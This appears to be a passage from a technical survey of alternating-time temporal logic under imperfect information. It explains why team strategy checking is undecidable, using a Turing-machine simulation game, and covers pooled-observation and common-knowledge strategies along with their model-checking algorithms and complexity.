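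The 2007 article by the same three authors has the tidiest version, limited to single choices and individual knowledge. It takes a STIT logic that contains Coalition Logic, adds only the standard laws of knowledge for each agent, and proves the resulting axioms complete. The article also objects to every approach based on ATEL. Uniformity compares actions by name, and the models require states an agent cannot tell apart to offer actions with the same names. If the blind agent's toggle is renamed "put the light on" in one state and "put the light off" in the other, the states no longer offer the same actions, so the models must treat the agent as able to tell them apart, even though only the labels have changed.

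The objection shows that names carry information in those models, but not that the approach fails. Someone who models the game must decide which movements feel the same to the agent, and a name is one way to record that decision. The STIT version records it in the relation between state–choice pairs. A later article, *Ability and knowledge*, confirms that the traditions are close by translating a family of models of knowledge and action into STIT models with labelled actions. It also finds that the extended STIT language is more expressive. Broersen and colleagues left group knowledge out of their complete system, and noted that adding the usual principles for common knowledge is not guaranteed to preserve completeness.

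## 1998 to 2011: why teams with memory and private observations cannot be checked in general

Perfect recall helps a coalition that sees only part of the state, but it also means that no algorithm can check the coalition's abilities in general. Alur and colleagues state this as a theorem in the article on ATL. Their two-sentence proof cites a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis, who had shown that no algorithm can decide, for every finite game, whether a team with incomplete information can force the play to a goal. That question is the same as checking the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇p. Many authors repeated the claim, but nobody published a full proof until Dima and Ţiplea did in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

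The difficulty arises only for teams. Alur and colleagues prove that checking is EXPTIME-complete if every strategic operator in a formula names a single agent, at least in games where the players take turns. One can solve such a game by tracking the set of states the play may be in, given what the agent has observed. A finite game has finitely many sets of states, so they form a larger finite game in which the agent always knows the position. Reif and Peterson (1981) trace this powerset construction to Reif's 1979 work on two-player games in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*. For a team, one set per member is not enough, because what one member should do depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they have seen.

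### Forerunners in game theory and system design

The standard way to prove a problem undecidable is to show that solving it would also solve the halting problem for Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with a finite list of control states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts when it starts on a blank tape.

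Peterson and Reif (1979), in *Multiple-person alternation*, extended alternating Turing machines to model team games of incomplete information. They concluded that no algorithm can decide the outcome of a certain three-player game that uses a constant amount of space. In their argument, two teammates separately recite the successive configurations of a Turing machine. A configuration consists of the tape contents, head position and control state. The opponent asks each teammate for symbols without letting the other know. By letting one teammate get a configuration ahead, the opponent can check that each configuration follows from the one before, using only a fixed amount of memory.

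Nearly thirty years later, Demaine and Hearn, in *Constraint Logic*, found two faults in Peterson and Reif's work. First, one game that Peterson and Reif had declared undecidable is decidable as they defined it, because its players may change all their variables in a single turn, so nobody can make a threat that the opponent has to answer. Second, the proof works only if neither teammate knows how many turns the other has had. If everyone moves in a fixed order, the teammate who is behind knows that nobody can check him, and he can recite nonsense. Demaine and Hearn repair the proof by having each teammate keep up two identical recitations. In every round the opponent privately asks each teammate for the next symbol of one of his two recitations. Neither can then rule out that the opponent is comparing his symbol with a recitation that is exactly one configuration behind, so both must recite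 correctly.

A game with finitely many positions can be undecidable even though some position must eventually repeat. Demaine and Hearn explain that the players do not know when a position has repeated, so they may need the whole history to play well.

Computer scientists met the same obstacle when they tried to generate programs automatically. Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, considered the task of finding a finite-state program for each of several connected processors so that together they meet a temporal logic specification whatever inputs arrive. The processors are in effect a coalition with private observations, and the environment that supplies the inputs is the opponent. According to Finkbeiner and Schewe, in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, Pnueli and Rosner proved the task undecidable for an environment and just two independent processors.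 Finkbeiner and Schewe then showed that the task is undecidable for exactly those arrangements of processors that contain an "information fork", in which two processors receive information from the environment and neither can fully deduce what the other has received.

Alur and colleagues regarded these results as settling an easier, asynchronous case, in which a player may not know how many moves the others have made. In ATL, agents with perfect recall always know how many steps have passed, so an undecidability proof has to rely on their uncertainty about something other than the time.

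### A game that runs a Turing machine

For any deterministic Turing machine M, Dima and Ţiplea construct a game in which agents 1 and 2 form a team against agent 3. The basic fact ok is true in every state of the game except one error state. The formula to check is the same for every M. It is ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩□ok, which means that the team can avoid the error state forever. This formula is true at the initial state exactly when M never halts on a blank tape. An algorithm that could check the formula in every game would therefore solve the halting problem.

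The first part of the game works like a corridor of numbered rooms. The play reaches room 1 after one step, room 2 after two steps, and so on for as long as agent 3 wishes. Agent 1 sees a signal, the proposition p₁, in odd-numbered rooms. Agent 2 sees another, p₂, in even-numbered rooms. These are the only facts that either of them ever observes. At the start and in every room, agent 3 can take the play out of the corridor for good:

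- Leaving at the start puts the play at the left border of the tape.
- Leaving from room 1 puts it in cell 1, from room 3 in cell 2, from room 5 in cell 3, and so on.
- Leaving from room 2 puts it in gap 1, which lies between cells 1 and 2, from room 4 in gap 2, and so on.

The game is finite. The odd-numbered rooms are all one state, and the even-numbered rooms are all another. A play in cell 1 and a play in cell 7 can also be in the same state, such as "a cell that contains the symbol a", and differ only in their histories.

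After the play has left the corridor, each team member can remember only the signals. Agent 1 has seen one signal whether the play left from room 1 or from room 2, so he cannot tell cell 1 from gap 1. Agent 2 has seen one signal whether it left from room 2 or from room 3, so she cannot tell gap 1 from cell 2. She has seen none if the play is at the border or in cell 1. The positions therefore form a chain, in which each link carries the number of the agent who cannot tell its two ends apart:

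border —2— cell 1 —1— gap 1 —2— cell 2 —1— gap 2 —2— cell 3 …

Under a fixed team strategy, agent 3 can produce n + 1 histories of n steps, of which n have left the corridor at different moments and one is still inside. These histories make up level n of the play tree. At levels 3, 5, 7 and so on, the states of the cells, read from left to right, spell out a configuration of M. A cell's state records its symbol and, if the head is there, the control state. Each play contains only one cell or gap, so the tape is spread across the different plays that agent 3 could have chosen. This lets a finite game represent an unlimited tape. Every two steps add one more blank cell, and the head moves one cell at a time, so it never runs out of room.

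### One move to the right

A wrong action sends the play to the error state. At most positions the only safe choice for agents 1 and 2 is to do nothing. At the others, the team must carry out the computation to avoid the error state.

The first exception puts the head on the tape. At the border, after two steps, agent 2 must perform a special action that means "start in control state q₀". She cannot tell the border from cell 1, so under a uniform strategy she must do the same in cell 1. There the action places the head on the blank cell, in state q₀. Level 3 then represents M's initial configuration.

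Suppose that M has the rule "in state q₀ on a blank, write a, change to state q₁ and move right". Simulating this rule takes two steps of the game.

1. In cell 1, the rules allow only one safe pair of actions. Agent 1 must announce "q₀ to q₁, right" and agent 2 must do nothing. The cell then contains a, and the head is gone from it. Agent 1 cannot tell cell 1 from gap 1, so he must make the same announcement in gap 1. In gap 1 the announcement changes the state to one that stores the message.
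2. In the gap with the stored message, agent 2 must now make the same announcement while agent 1 does nothing. This clears the gap. Agent 2 cannot tell gap 1 from cell 2, so she must also make the announcement in cell 2. There it puts the head on the blank cell, in state q₁.

| Steps taken | Border | Cell 1 | Gap 1 | Cell 2 | Gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | border | blank, head in q₀ | empty | not yet reached | not yet reached |
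| 4 | border | a | message "q₀ to q₁, right" | blank | not yet reached |
| 5 | border | a | empty | blank, head in q₁ | empty |

At level 3 the cells represent a blank tape with the head on cell 1, and at level 5 they represent a tape with the symbol a in cell 1 and the head on cell 2, which is the step M takes. The information moves to the right because each agent has to act the same way in two histories, and each pair of histories overlaps with the next. The agents exchange no messages, and agent 1 never learns whether he is in cell 1 or in gap 1.

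For a move to the left, the agents exchange roles. Agent 2 starts the move in the head's cell and in the gap to the left, and agent 1 continues it from that gap into the next cell. The article's list of transitions mistakenly leaves the head in the old control state after a move and gives one of the left-moving actions to agent 1. The article's explanation and its definition of the strategies are correct on both points.

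M can halt in two ways, and the team fails in both. If M has no rule for its control state and the symbol under the head, no action is safe in the cell with the head. If M's rule would move the head left from cell 1, agent 2 must announce the move in cell 1 and therefore also at the border, where only doing nothing is safe.

If M never halts, the team has a safe strategy. Each agent counts the steps, works out M's current configuration, and makes an announcement if the head's position requires one from the two places where the agent may be. Conversely, suppose that some strategy keeps the team safe forever. Level 3 must then represent M's initial configuration, and by induction each later odd level must represent the configuration that follows the one two levels earlier. M therefore always has a next configuration and never halts.

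The agents' strategies in this proof are primitive recursive, meaning a program can compute them using only loops whose length it fixes before each loop starts. Dima and Ţiplea infer that the undecidability comes mainly from imperfect information rather than from complicated strategies. The result also doesn't depend much on how one defines ability. Alur and colleagues require the members of a coalition to be able to observe their goal, while agents 1 and 2 cannot observe ok. Letting them observe it would change nothing, because ok is true at every moment of every safe play. Dima and Ţiplea prove the theorem for objective ability and add that the construction also works when the agents must know the strategy de re. This requires adding a mark by which both agents can recognise the initial state. Without the mark, their strategy would also have to succeed from the error state, which they could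 not tell apart from the initial state.

An algorithm can still settle some cases of an undecidable problem. For the formula ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩□ok, it can test whether the team has a strategy that is safe for one step, then for two, then for three, since there are finitely many strategies to try at each length. If the team cannot stay safe for ever, the search eventually reaches a length at which every strategy fails. If the team can, the search runs for ever without establishing this. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇p, the formula to which Yannakakis's result applies, the search eventually confirms that the team can win if it can, but may run for ever if it cannot.

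### What the chain means in terms of knowledge

If agent 3 takes the play into cell 1 and 100 steps pass, agent 1 considers it possible that the play is in gap 1. In gap 1, agent 2 would consider cell 2 possible, and in cell 2, agent 1 would consider gap 2 possible. The chain continues through all 101 histories of that length. Something is common knowledge between the two agents only if it holds in all of these histories, so they have common knowledge of how many steps have passed but almost none of where the play is. Together, however, they know exactly where it is, because agent 1 has seen one signal, agent 2 has seen none, and only cell 1 fits both observations. Their distributed knowledge is complete throughout the game.

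If the two agents could act on their pooled observations, they would stay safe in every game of this kind, even one built from a machine that halts. At the border, agent 2 would perform the starting action once, and everywhere else both agents would do nothing. In cell 1 they would know they were not at the border, so they would never have to put the head on the tape, and no computation would start. Work between 2008 and 2010 showed that checking is decidable for pooled strategies.

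Without pooling, one strategy has to work along the whole chain. Agent 1's action in cell 1 also has to suit gap 1, where the outcome depends on an action of agent 2 that also has to suit cell 2. A summary of the situation would have to include what agent 1 considers possible, what he considers it possible that agent 2 considers possible, and so on. Each step of the game adds a link to the chain, and the contents of the cells along it can form any configuration that M reaches. If an algorithm could always compress this into a fixed, finite set of summaries that were still enough for choosing the right actions, one could solve the team's game like a single agent's game. The halting problem would then be decidable, so no such algorithm exists.

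Berwanger and Mathew (2014), in *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps*, find the same pattern in the earlier undecidability proofs for games and distributed systems. Two players become uncertain about the state and can win only by attaining common knowledge of some property of the history, which requires them to maintain ever higher levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge. Undecidability also arises without strategies. Berwanger and Mathew cite van der Meyden and Shilov's result that no algorithm can decide in general whether the players attain common knowledge of a basic fact, even if everyone can count the steps.

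The chain needs two agents who each see something the other does not. Reif and Peterson already knew that the problem becomes decidable if the team's members can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees. They also state that for any other arrangement, some game is undecidable.

*Cooperating in Video Games?* (Coulombe and Lynch, 2018) describes a very simple game of this kind, in which two teammates and an opponent feed bits to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. In each round the opponent, who sees the automaton's state, enters two bits. The first teammate sees only the first bit, the second teammate sees only the second, and each enters a bit of her own. Certain states of the automaton are wins for the team and others are wins for the opponent. Whether the team can force a win is undecidable, and the paper uses this game to prove the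 same for team play in well-known video games, including *Team Fortress 2* and *Mario Kart*. *Characterizing the Decidability of Finite State Automata Team Games with Communication* (2022) shows that such games remain undecidable if the teammates communicate at a lower rate than they move, and become decidable when communication reaches that rate.

### Finite memory does not restore decidability

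The agents in Dima and Ţiplea's game may need more and more memory as M's tape fills up. Real devices have limited memory, which raises the question of whether checking becomes possible if strategies may use only a finite amount. Vester (2013) studied two versions of this restriction in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*.

In both versions, a strategy is an automaton with k memory values. After each observation, it updates its memory and chooses an action based on its memory value and the current observation. A strategy with one memory value is memoryless. Under imperfect information, agents can enforce more with a larger k. Vester's example is a player who must wait exactly k rounds and then act, although all states except the initial one look the same to him. An automaton with k memory values can count the rounds. One with fewer must return to an earlier value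 before the time is up, and then repeats its behaviour.

Checking is decidable if the input includes a number k that limits each coalition member to k memory values. An algorithm can guess an automaton of that size for each member, combine these automata with the game into an ordinary transition graph, and check the goal on that graph. For ATL the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete when k is written as a string of k marks, as in the memoryless case. For ATL* it is PSPACE-complete.

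The problem is undecidable for games with three or more players when strategies may use any finite amount of memory, with no limit fixed in advance. Dima and Ţiplea's proof does not show this, because their team's safe strategy may require infinite memory. Vester sketches a different reduction, from the problem of whether a Turing machine ever repeats a configuration. A machine that halts is taken to stay in its last configuration forever, so halting counts as repeating.

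In Vester's game, players 1 and 2 both wait for a signal, which each can receive at most once. Player 3 decides when player 1 receives it, and whether player 2 receives it in the same round or in the next one. A player who gets the signal after round v must recite the machine's v-th configuration, one symbol at a time. Player 3 can then send the play into one of three tests:

- If both players receive the signal after round 1, both must recite the initial configuration.
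- If both receive it in the same later round, their recitations must be identical.
- If player 2 receives it one round after player 1, player 2's configuration must be the successor of player 1's.

The players cannot see which test they are in, so the tests together determine every recitation. Player 1 must recite the first configuration after round 1. Player 2 must therefore recite the second configuration after round 2, in case player 1 received the signal one round earlier. Player 1 must then also recite the second configuration after round 2, in case both received the signal together. The argument alternates between the two players in this way through all later rounds, as in Dima and Ţiplea's chain.

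What a player recites depends only on the memory value when the signal arrives, because every later observation is the same. A strategy with k memory values can therefore recite at most k different configurations. If the machine repeats a configuration, its run loops from then on, and finite memory is enough. Otherwise no finite memory is enough, although the team can still win with perfect recall by computing as many configurations as it needs. No algorithm can decide whether a machine ever repeats a configuration, so none can decide whether the team has a finite-memory winning strategy.

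The same game shows that some coalitions need infinite memory to achieve a simple safety goal. A designer who would accept any finite memory can run the decidable test with k = 1, then k = 2, and so on, which will find a finite-memory strategy if one exists. If none exists, the test fails at every k, and the designer has no general method for deciding when to stop.

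## 2008 to 2010: strategies based on pooled observations

In Dima and Ţiplea's game, the teammates have to simulate a Turing machine only because neither can act on what the other has seen. If every member's action may depend on everything the coalition has observed, the coalition behaves like a single agent that sees whatever any member sees, and an algorithm can check what it can enforce. *Model-checking strategic ability and knowledge of the past of communicating coalitions* (Guelev and Dima, 2008) builds a version of ATL on this idea. *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (Dima, Enea and Guelev, 2010) develops it into a logic of "communicating coalitions" that also has an operator for distributed knowledge.

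### One strategy for the whole coalition

In the 2010 logic, each agent observes a fixed set of basic facts, and a coalition A observes every fact that at least one member observes. Write O_A for these facts. What A has seen so far is then a finite sequence of subsets of O_A, one for each moment of the play. A strategy for A is a function

σ : (2^{O_A})* → C_A

where (2^{O_A})* is the set of all such sequences and C_A is the set of joint actions of A. Earlier semantics used a separate function for each member, and its input was what that member alone had seen. Here a single function takes in everyone's observations and returns an action for everyone.

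In the shell game, the pair {g1, g2} can therefore wait and then have g2 pick the shell where g1 saw the ball go. So the formula ⟨⟨{g1, g2}⟩⟩◇win is true at the initial state q_0, whereas it was false when each guesser had to follow a separate uniform strategy.

Two histories look the same to A, written h ≈_A h′, when no member of A can tell them apart. The truth clause uses this relation, which is also the one that defines A's distributed knowledge:

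h ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ if and only if A has a strategy σ such that, for every history h′ with h ≈_A h′, every play that continues h′ and follows σ from there on satisfies φ.

The printed version of the clause also requires the play to have followed σ before h. Taken literally, this would make ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ true whenever A has a strategy that contradicts its own past actions, because there would be no plays left to check. The article's proof avoids this by using a strategy that agrees with those actions.

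Under this clause, a coalition with an ability always has distributed knowledge of it. Suppose that σ makes ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ true at h, and let h″ be another history that looks the same to A. Because ≈_A is an equivalence relation, exactly the same histories look like h″ as look like h. The clause therefore requires σ to work on the same plays in both cases, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is also true at h″. Hence ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ implies D_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, and the converse holds because whatever is known is true. By the same reasoning, a coalition has distributed knowledge of its inabilities. This reasoning does not carry over to general knowledge, whose relation is often not transitive. Since one σ has to work for every h′, the coalition's knowledge of its ability is de re.

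### The supervisor

Dima and colleagues describe these strategies as the work of a "virtual supervisor" who knows what the coalition's members knew before it formed. At every step, the members report what they see to the supervisor, who tells each of them only what to do next.

It may seem simpler to let the members talk to each other, but then they would remember what they had heard after the coalition ended. This matters for formulas that mention several coalitions in turn. Suppose that the shell game has an extra round between the hiding and the picking, in which everyone waits. The guessers form a coalition until the end of that round, after which g2 has to win alone:

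⟨⟨{g1, g2}⟩⟩○⟨⟨{g1, g2}⟩⟩○⟨⟨g2⟩⟩○win

If g1 could tell g2 during the extra round where the ball was, g2 could win. With a supervisor, g2 has heard only "wait", so the formula is false at the start.

The logic needs this restriction because it defines each agent's knowledge by that agent's own observations and actions. A history records states and actions but not which coalitions formed. If members kept what they had pooled, two agents with the same observations and actions could know different things, and a history would no longer determine what each agent knows.

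Instructions can still reveal information, since g2 can infer from "pick left" where the ball is if he knows the plan. The semantics does not model this inference, because an agent's knowledge depends on all histories of the game that match his experience, including those in which he picked left for no reason. The supervisor also needs a reliable channel to every member before every move, and it must use none of the coalition's resources, an assumption that later logics drop.

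### Alice and Bob

The example in the article concerns a married couple who work for the same company. Each morning someone outside the model gives each of them a task. Task x takes less time than task y, and they never both get y. After work, one of them has to pick up their child from the nursery and the other has to do the shopping. The supermarket closes early, so whoever had task y cannot shop. The formula for their goal is

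⟨⟨{Alice, Bob}⟩⟩(valid U (c ∧ s))

where c means that someone has picked up the child, s means that someone has done the shopping, and valid is true in every state except a dead end to which all illegal moves lead.

With pooled observations, the formula is true. If one of the two people has y, that person goes to the nursery and the other goes shopping. If both have x, the supervisor can send either of them to either place.

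Dima and colleagues state that the formula is false if Alice and Bob each act only on their own observations. If Alice has y, she must go to the nursery, so Bob, who then has x, must go shopping. But Bob cannot tell whether Alice has x or y, so he must go shopping whenever he has x. By the same argument, Alice must go shopping whenever she has x. If both have x, they both go shopping and the child spends the night at the nursery.

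Agreeing on a plan in the morning does not help, because nobody knows the tasks yet. But they need to share very little information later. If Alice tells Bob her task, she can shop when she has x and go to the nursery when she has y, while he does the other job. They also need perfect recall, because they can tell that a task is finished only by remembering how long they have worked.

### Splitting the states

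The algorithm for this logic, like ATL's, evaluates a formula from the inside out. It replaces each subformula with a new basic fact once it has found where the subformula is true. In ATL this only adds labels to the game's states. In this logic, the truth of a subformula can depend on how the play reached a state, so the algorithm has to build a larger game whose states contain the relevant part of the history.

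For a coalition A, the construction replaces each state q with pairs (q, S), where S is the set of states that A considers possible when the play is in q.

1. At the start, S contains the initial states that look the same to A as the actual one.
2. When the play moves from q to q′, the new set S′ contains every state that could follow a state in S, given the actions that A's members took, and that looks the same to A as q′. The agents outside A may have done anything.

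Each history of the original game determines the sets S along the way, so the two games have the same plays and the same formulas are true in both. In the new game, distributed knowledge is easy to check, because D_A p is true at (q, S) exactly when p is true in every state of S.

In the shell game, splitting the states for g2 alone produces (q_L, {q_L, q_R}) and (q_R, {q_L, q_R}), and pairs every other state with the set containing only itself. Splitting for both guessers pairs every state with the set containing only itself, because g1 always knows the state. The couple's model has a start state and 14 numbered states. Three of the numbered states, one for each way of giving out the tasks, are each paired with the set of all three. Every other state is paired with the set containing only itself, so after this early stage Alice and Bob's combined observations identify the state exactly.

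The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○p is true at (q, S) if A has a single joint action that leads from every state in S to a state where p holds, whatever the others do. In q_L, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○win is therefore false for g2 alone and true for the pair, as before.

### Goals that a coalition reaches without noticing

Longer goals are harder because the coalition may be unable to see that it has reached them. For example, agent a is in a windowless room with a button. When she presses it, a lamp outside flashes exactly once, one or two steps later, and another agent chooses which. She sees nothing. The states are start, waiting, flash and over. She can guarantee that the lamp will flash by pressing the button, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇flash is true at the start.

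ATL's step-by-step method gives the wrong answer here. It begins with the situations in which the lamp is flashing, and adds those from which a can force the play into the set. The start is not added, because the next state may be waiting, which is not yet in the set. When the state is waiting, the next state is certain to be flash, but a does not know this, because as far as she knows the lamp may be flashing now and will then be dark from the next step on. So the method adds nothing, and its result is that she cannot ensure a flash.

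The solution is to record, for each state that coalition A considers possible, whether the play may have reached it without yet meeting the goal. For a goal p₁ U p₂, Dima and colleagues use pairs (R₁, R₂). R₂ contains every state that A considers possible, and R₁ contains the states in R₂ that the play can reach by a history on which p₁ has been true all along but p₂ has not been true yet. A state belongs to R₁ even if the play can also reach it by a history that has already met the goal.

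The pairs change as the coalition acts:

- At the start, R₂ = S, and R₁ consists of the states of S where p₂ is false. If neither p₁ nor p₂ is true in some state of S, the coalition has already failed.
- After a joint action, the coalition makes a new observation. The new R₂ contains the successors of R₂ that fit the observation. The new R₁ contains the successors of R₁ that fit it, except those where p₂ is true.
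- If some successor of a state in R₁ satisfies neither p₁ nor p₂, the joint action leads to failure.
- The goal is met on every history that fits the observations once R₁ is empty.

For the lamp, p₁ is always true and p₂ is flash. If a presses the button at once, the pairs develop like this:

| Steps taken | R₂: states that a considers possible | R₁: states with the flash still to come |
|---|---|---|
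| 0 | start | start |
| 1 | waiting, flash | waiting |
| 2 | flash, over | none |

Flash is never the only possible state, so a never knows that the lamp is flashing. After two steps, R₁ is empty, so the lamp must have flashed. Without R₁, the algorithm would have only the middle column and could not distinguish this game from one in which the lamp might never flash.

The supervisor's strategy is then a tree. Each node holds a pair and the joint action the coalition takes there, and its branches correspond to the possible next observations. The strategy succeeds if every path from the root reaches a pair whose R₁ is empty. A tree automaton, a finite machine that accepts or rejects infinite trees, checks this condition. Dima and colleagues prove that ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p₁ U p₂) is true at (q, S) exactly when the automaton for (q, S) accepts at least one tree, which a known algorithm can decide.

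One can also view the test as a game in which the supervisor chooses joint actions and an opponent chooses observations. Both see the current pair, so ATL's backward computation works if it is run on pairs instead of states. It starts with the set of pairs whose R₁ is empty and repeatedly adds pairs from which some joint action leads only to pairs already in the set. With n states there are at most 3ⁿ pairs, because each state is in both R₁ and R₂, in R₂ only, or in neither.

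For Alice and Bob, the tree begins at a pair containing only the initial state and branches when their observations reveal the tasks. Every branch ends at a pair whose R₁ is empty and whose R₂ contains only the state with the child collected and the fridge full. No tree succeeds for g2 alone in the shell game. After the hiding, both q_L and q_R are possible, and the goal has not been met in either. Whichever shell he picks, he may observe that he has lost, and R₁ then stays {q_lose} forever.

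Goals of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□p need no such record, because p has to be true at every moment on every history that A considers possible. The algorithm treats "p for ever" as a case of weak until, written p₁ W p₂, which is true if p₁ U p₂ is true or p₁ holds for ever. It uses the same pairs and accepts any tree that avoids failure. (The article's formal acceptance condition omits this last requirement, but its explanation includes it.)

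Bozianu, Dima and Enea (2013), in *Model checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics*, describe the same contrast between the two kinds of goal in a language that defines formulas as the smallest or largest solutions of equations. In this language ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□p is the largest solution Z of

Z ↔ ⋁_α K_a(p ∧ ⋀_β [α, β]Z)

Here α ranges over the actions of a and β over the joint actions of the others, and [α, β]Z means that Z is true after they act. In words, a has an action for which she knows that p is true now and that she will again have such an action at the next step. The language has no equivalent of ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(p₁ U p₂), although one can still express the question by changing the game.

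### Knowing that the goal has been met

The 2008 logic dealt with unobserved goals differently, through knowledge of the past. Although agent a never knows that the lamp is flashing, after two steps she knows that it has flashed. Something similar holds in every game where each state has finitely many possible successors. If a strategy guarantees ◇φ in such a game, there is a number n such that every play following the strategy reaches φ within n steps. Otherwise, plays following the strategy could go arbitrarily many steps without reaching φ, and some infinite play would never reach it. A coalition that counts steps therefore knows after n steps that φ has been true at least once.

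Guelev and Dima therefore treat every goal as the goal of eventually establishing that it holds, which reduces questions about strategies to questions about knowledge. In their logic, knowledge operators apply only to statements about the past, and the algorithm works by rewriting those statements. The 2010 logic lets knowledge operators apply to any of its formulas, including those about what coalitions can do, but has no operators for the past. *An Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Perfect Recall and Past* (2011), by the same three authors, restores the past operators. It gives axioms and proves them complete for a large part of the language. The remaining operators can be defined in that part if every state has finitely many successors.

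### The price of pooling

For a formula with a single coalition, the algorithm's work grows exponentially with the size of the game. It grows much faster when a formula nests the abilities or the knowledge of different coalitions. To evaluate D_B⟨⟨A⟩⟩○p, the algorithm first splits the states for A, because the truth of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○p depends on what A considers possible. It then has to split the resulting pairs (q, S) for B, and B's sets of these pairs describe what B considers possible about A's information.

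A game with n states has at most n·2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs (q, S). For five states that is 80, and a second split, applied to 80 states, could produce about 5 × 10²⁵. Most games produce far fewer. Splitting the shell game for g2 gives only five pairs. Splitting twice in a row for the same coalition adds nothing, because the first set already determines the second.

*Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2017) lists model checking for communicating coalitions as decidable, with non-elementary complexity. Each formula needs only finitely many layers of one coalition's information about another's information, whereas for teams with private observations the number of layers can grow with the length of the play.

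Knowledge operators alone are enough to make the problem this hard. If nobody in a game has a choice of action, but each state may have several successors, and we add an onlooker who sees the whole state, then ⟨⟨onlooker⟩⟩φ means that φ holds in every possible continuation. The logic therefore contains an ordinary logic of knowledge and time. In *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano (2019) determined the exact complexity of checking such logics when agents have perfect recall. It depends on the formula's alternation depth, which measures how often the formula switches between the knowledge of different agents. For example, K_a¬K_a p has depth one and K_a K_b p has depth two. The problem is PSPACE-complete at depth one and takes exponential memory at depth two, and every further level adds another exponential.

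Alur and colleagues avoid this tower for formulas that name only single agents. Under objective ability, the truth of a subformula depends on the state alone, so they can just add new labels to the original game.

The same growth appears outside games. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) trace it to repeated subset constructions in monitors, which are programs that check a running system and track what an observer could know. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) studies a logic with past operators and time limits in which formulas never nest one agent's knowledge inside another's. Even there, model checking is EXPSPACE-complete, and it is still open how the complexity grows once such nesting is allowed.

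## 2012: strategies based on common knowledge alone

Pooled strategies let each member of a coalition act on everything that any member has observed. In *Model-Checking Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategies Based on Common Knowledge Is Undecidable*, Diaconu and Dima (2012) instead let members act only on what is common knowledge among them. They prove that no algorithm can check in general what such a coalition can enforce, even though its members act on less information than they would if they followed their private observations.

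### Acting alike on linked histories

Two histories h and h′ are linked for a coalition A, written h ≈_A^C h′, if a chain of histories connects them in which each looks the same as the next to some member of A. This relation defines A's common knowledge. A common-knowledge strategy for A picks a joint action after every history, and the same one after linked histories. A member who can tell two linked histories apart must still act the same way after both.

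The truth clause for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ has the same form as the one for pooled strategies, except that ≈_A^C replaces ≈_A. The strategy must succeed from every history linked to the actual one by ≈_A^C. Any two linked histories are linked to the same histories, so a coalition that has an ability always has common knowledge that it does.

Private, or individual, strategies lie between these two extremes. If no member can tell h from h′, then no particular member a can, and if a cannot, the two histories are linked:

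h ≈_A h′ ⇒ h ≈_a h′ ⇒ h ≈_A^C h′

The more pairs a relation contains, the more often it forces a strategy to repeat an action. The strategies are therefore nested in the reverse order:

common-knowledge strategies ⊆ individual strategies ⊆ pooled strategies

The first inclusion holds because two histories that look the same to agent a are linked, so under a common-knowledge strategy agent a takes the same action in both, as uniformity requires. The second holds because, if no member can tell two histories apart, each member's individual strategy gives the same action in both, so the joint action is the same.

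All three classes are the same for a coalition with one member. For larger coalitions the inclusions can be strict, as the shell game shows. Its two histories after the hiding, h_L and h_R, look the same to g2, so they are linked for the pair. The table includes the swapped game, in which g1 picks and g2 waits.

| Strategy for {g1, g2} | Common-knowledge | Individual | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| g2 always picks left | yes | yes | yes |
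| g1 picks the shell where she saw the ball go | no | yes | yes |
| g2 picks the shell where g1 saw the ball go | no | no | yes |

In the swapped game, g1 can win alone but the pair {g1, g2} cannot, although g2 can only wait. Coalition monotonicity therefore fails. g1 may use what she saw when she acts alone, but not in a coalition with g2, because he did not see it.

### Why a member would ignore what she sees

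Diaconu and Dima chose these strategies because they let coalition members predict one another. Once Alice and Bob agree on a common-knowledge strategy, Alice always knows exactly which actions Bob has taken. Every history that she cannot tell from the actual one is linked to it, and Bob does the same in all of them. If she reads Bob's log to check that he did his part, she learns nothing about his observations beyond what she knew when they fixed the strategy.

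With individual strategies, the log can leak information. In the swapped shell game, if g2 knows the strategy and reads that g1 picked left, he learns that she saw the ball go left. Under a common-knowledge strategy, she would have picked left in either case. Diaconu and Dima don't model trust between the agents or the reading of logs, so the example explains their definition but isn't used in their theorem.

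These strategies are also exactly the ones under which, after every history, each member can tell from her own information what every member will do next. If the members can always do this, each member's action stays the same along every link of a chain, and therefore across all linked histories. So if everyone knows the next joint action after every history, that action is also common knowledge.

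Common knowledge can also be a condition on the plan instead of on the members' actions. In the robots' card game, both robots knew a winning plan, but that did not guarantee that each expected the other to follow it. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by requiring the plan to be common knowledge. Unlike in Diaconu and Dima's semantics, members still act on private observations. In the swapped shell game, the pair has common knowledge that "g1 picks the shell where she saw the ball go" wins. This meets the 2020 paper's condition but not Diaconu and Dima's, because g1's action depends on something g2 does not know.

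### A computation as a chain of histories

In the undecidability proof, agents 1 and 2 have a single action in every state, so they have only one joint strategy. In Diaconu and Dima's games, the same joint action can lead to several next states. In a concurrent game structure, a third agent can choose among these states.

If agents 1 and 2 have only one strategy, ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩□φ is true when φ stays true on every continuation of every history linked to the present one. They then have common knowledge that φ will always hold, so any method for checking the logic would also have to check common knowledge over time. Diaconu and Dima adapted a construction from earlier work on that problem, including Shilov and Garanina's *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints* (2002).

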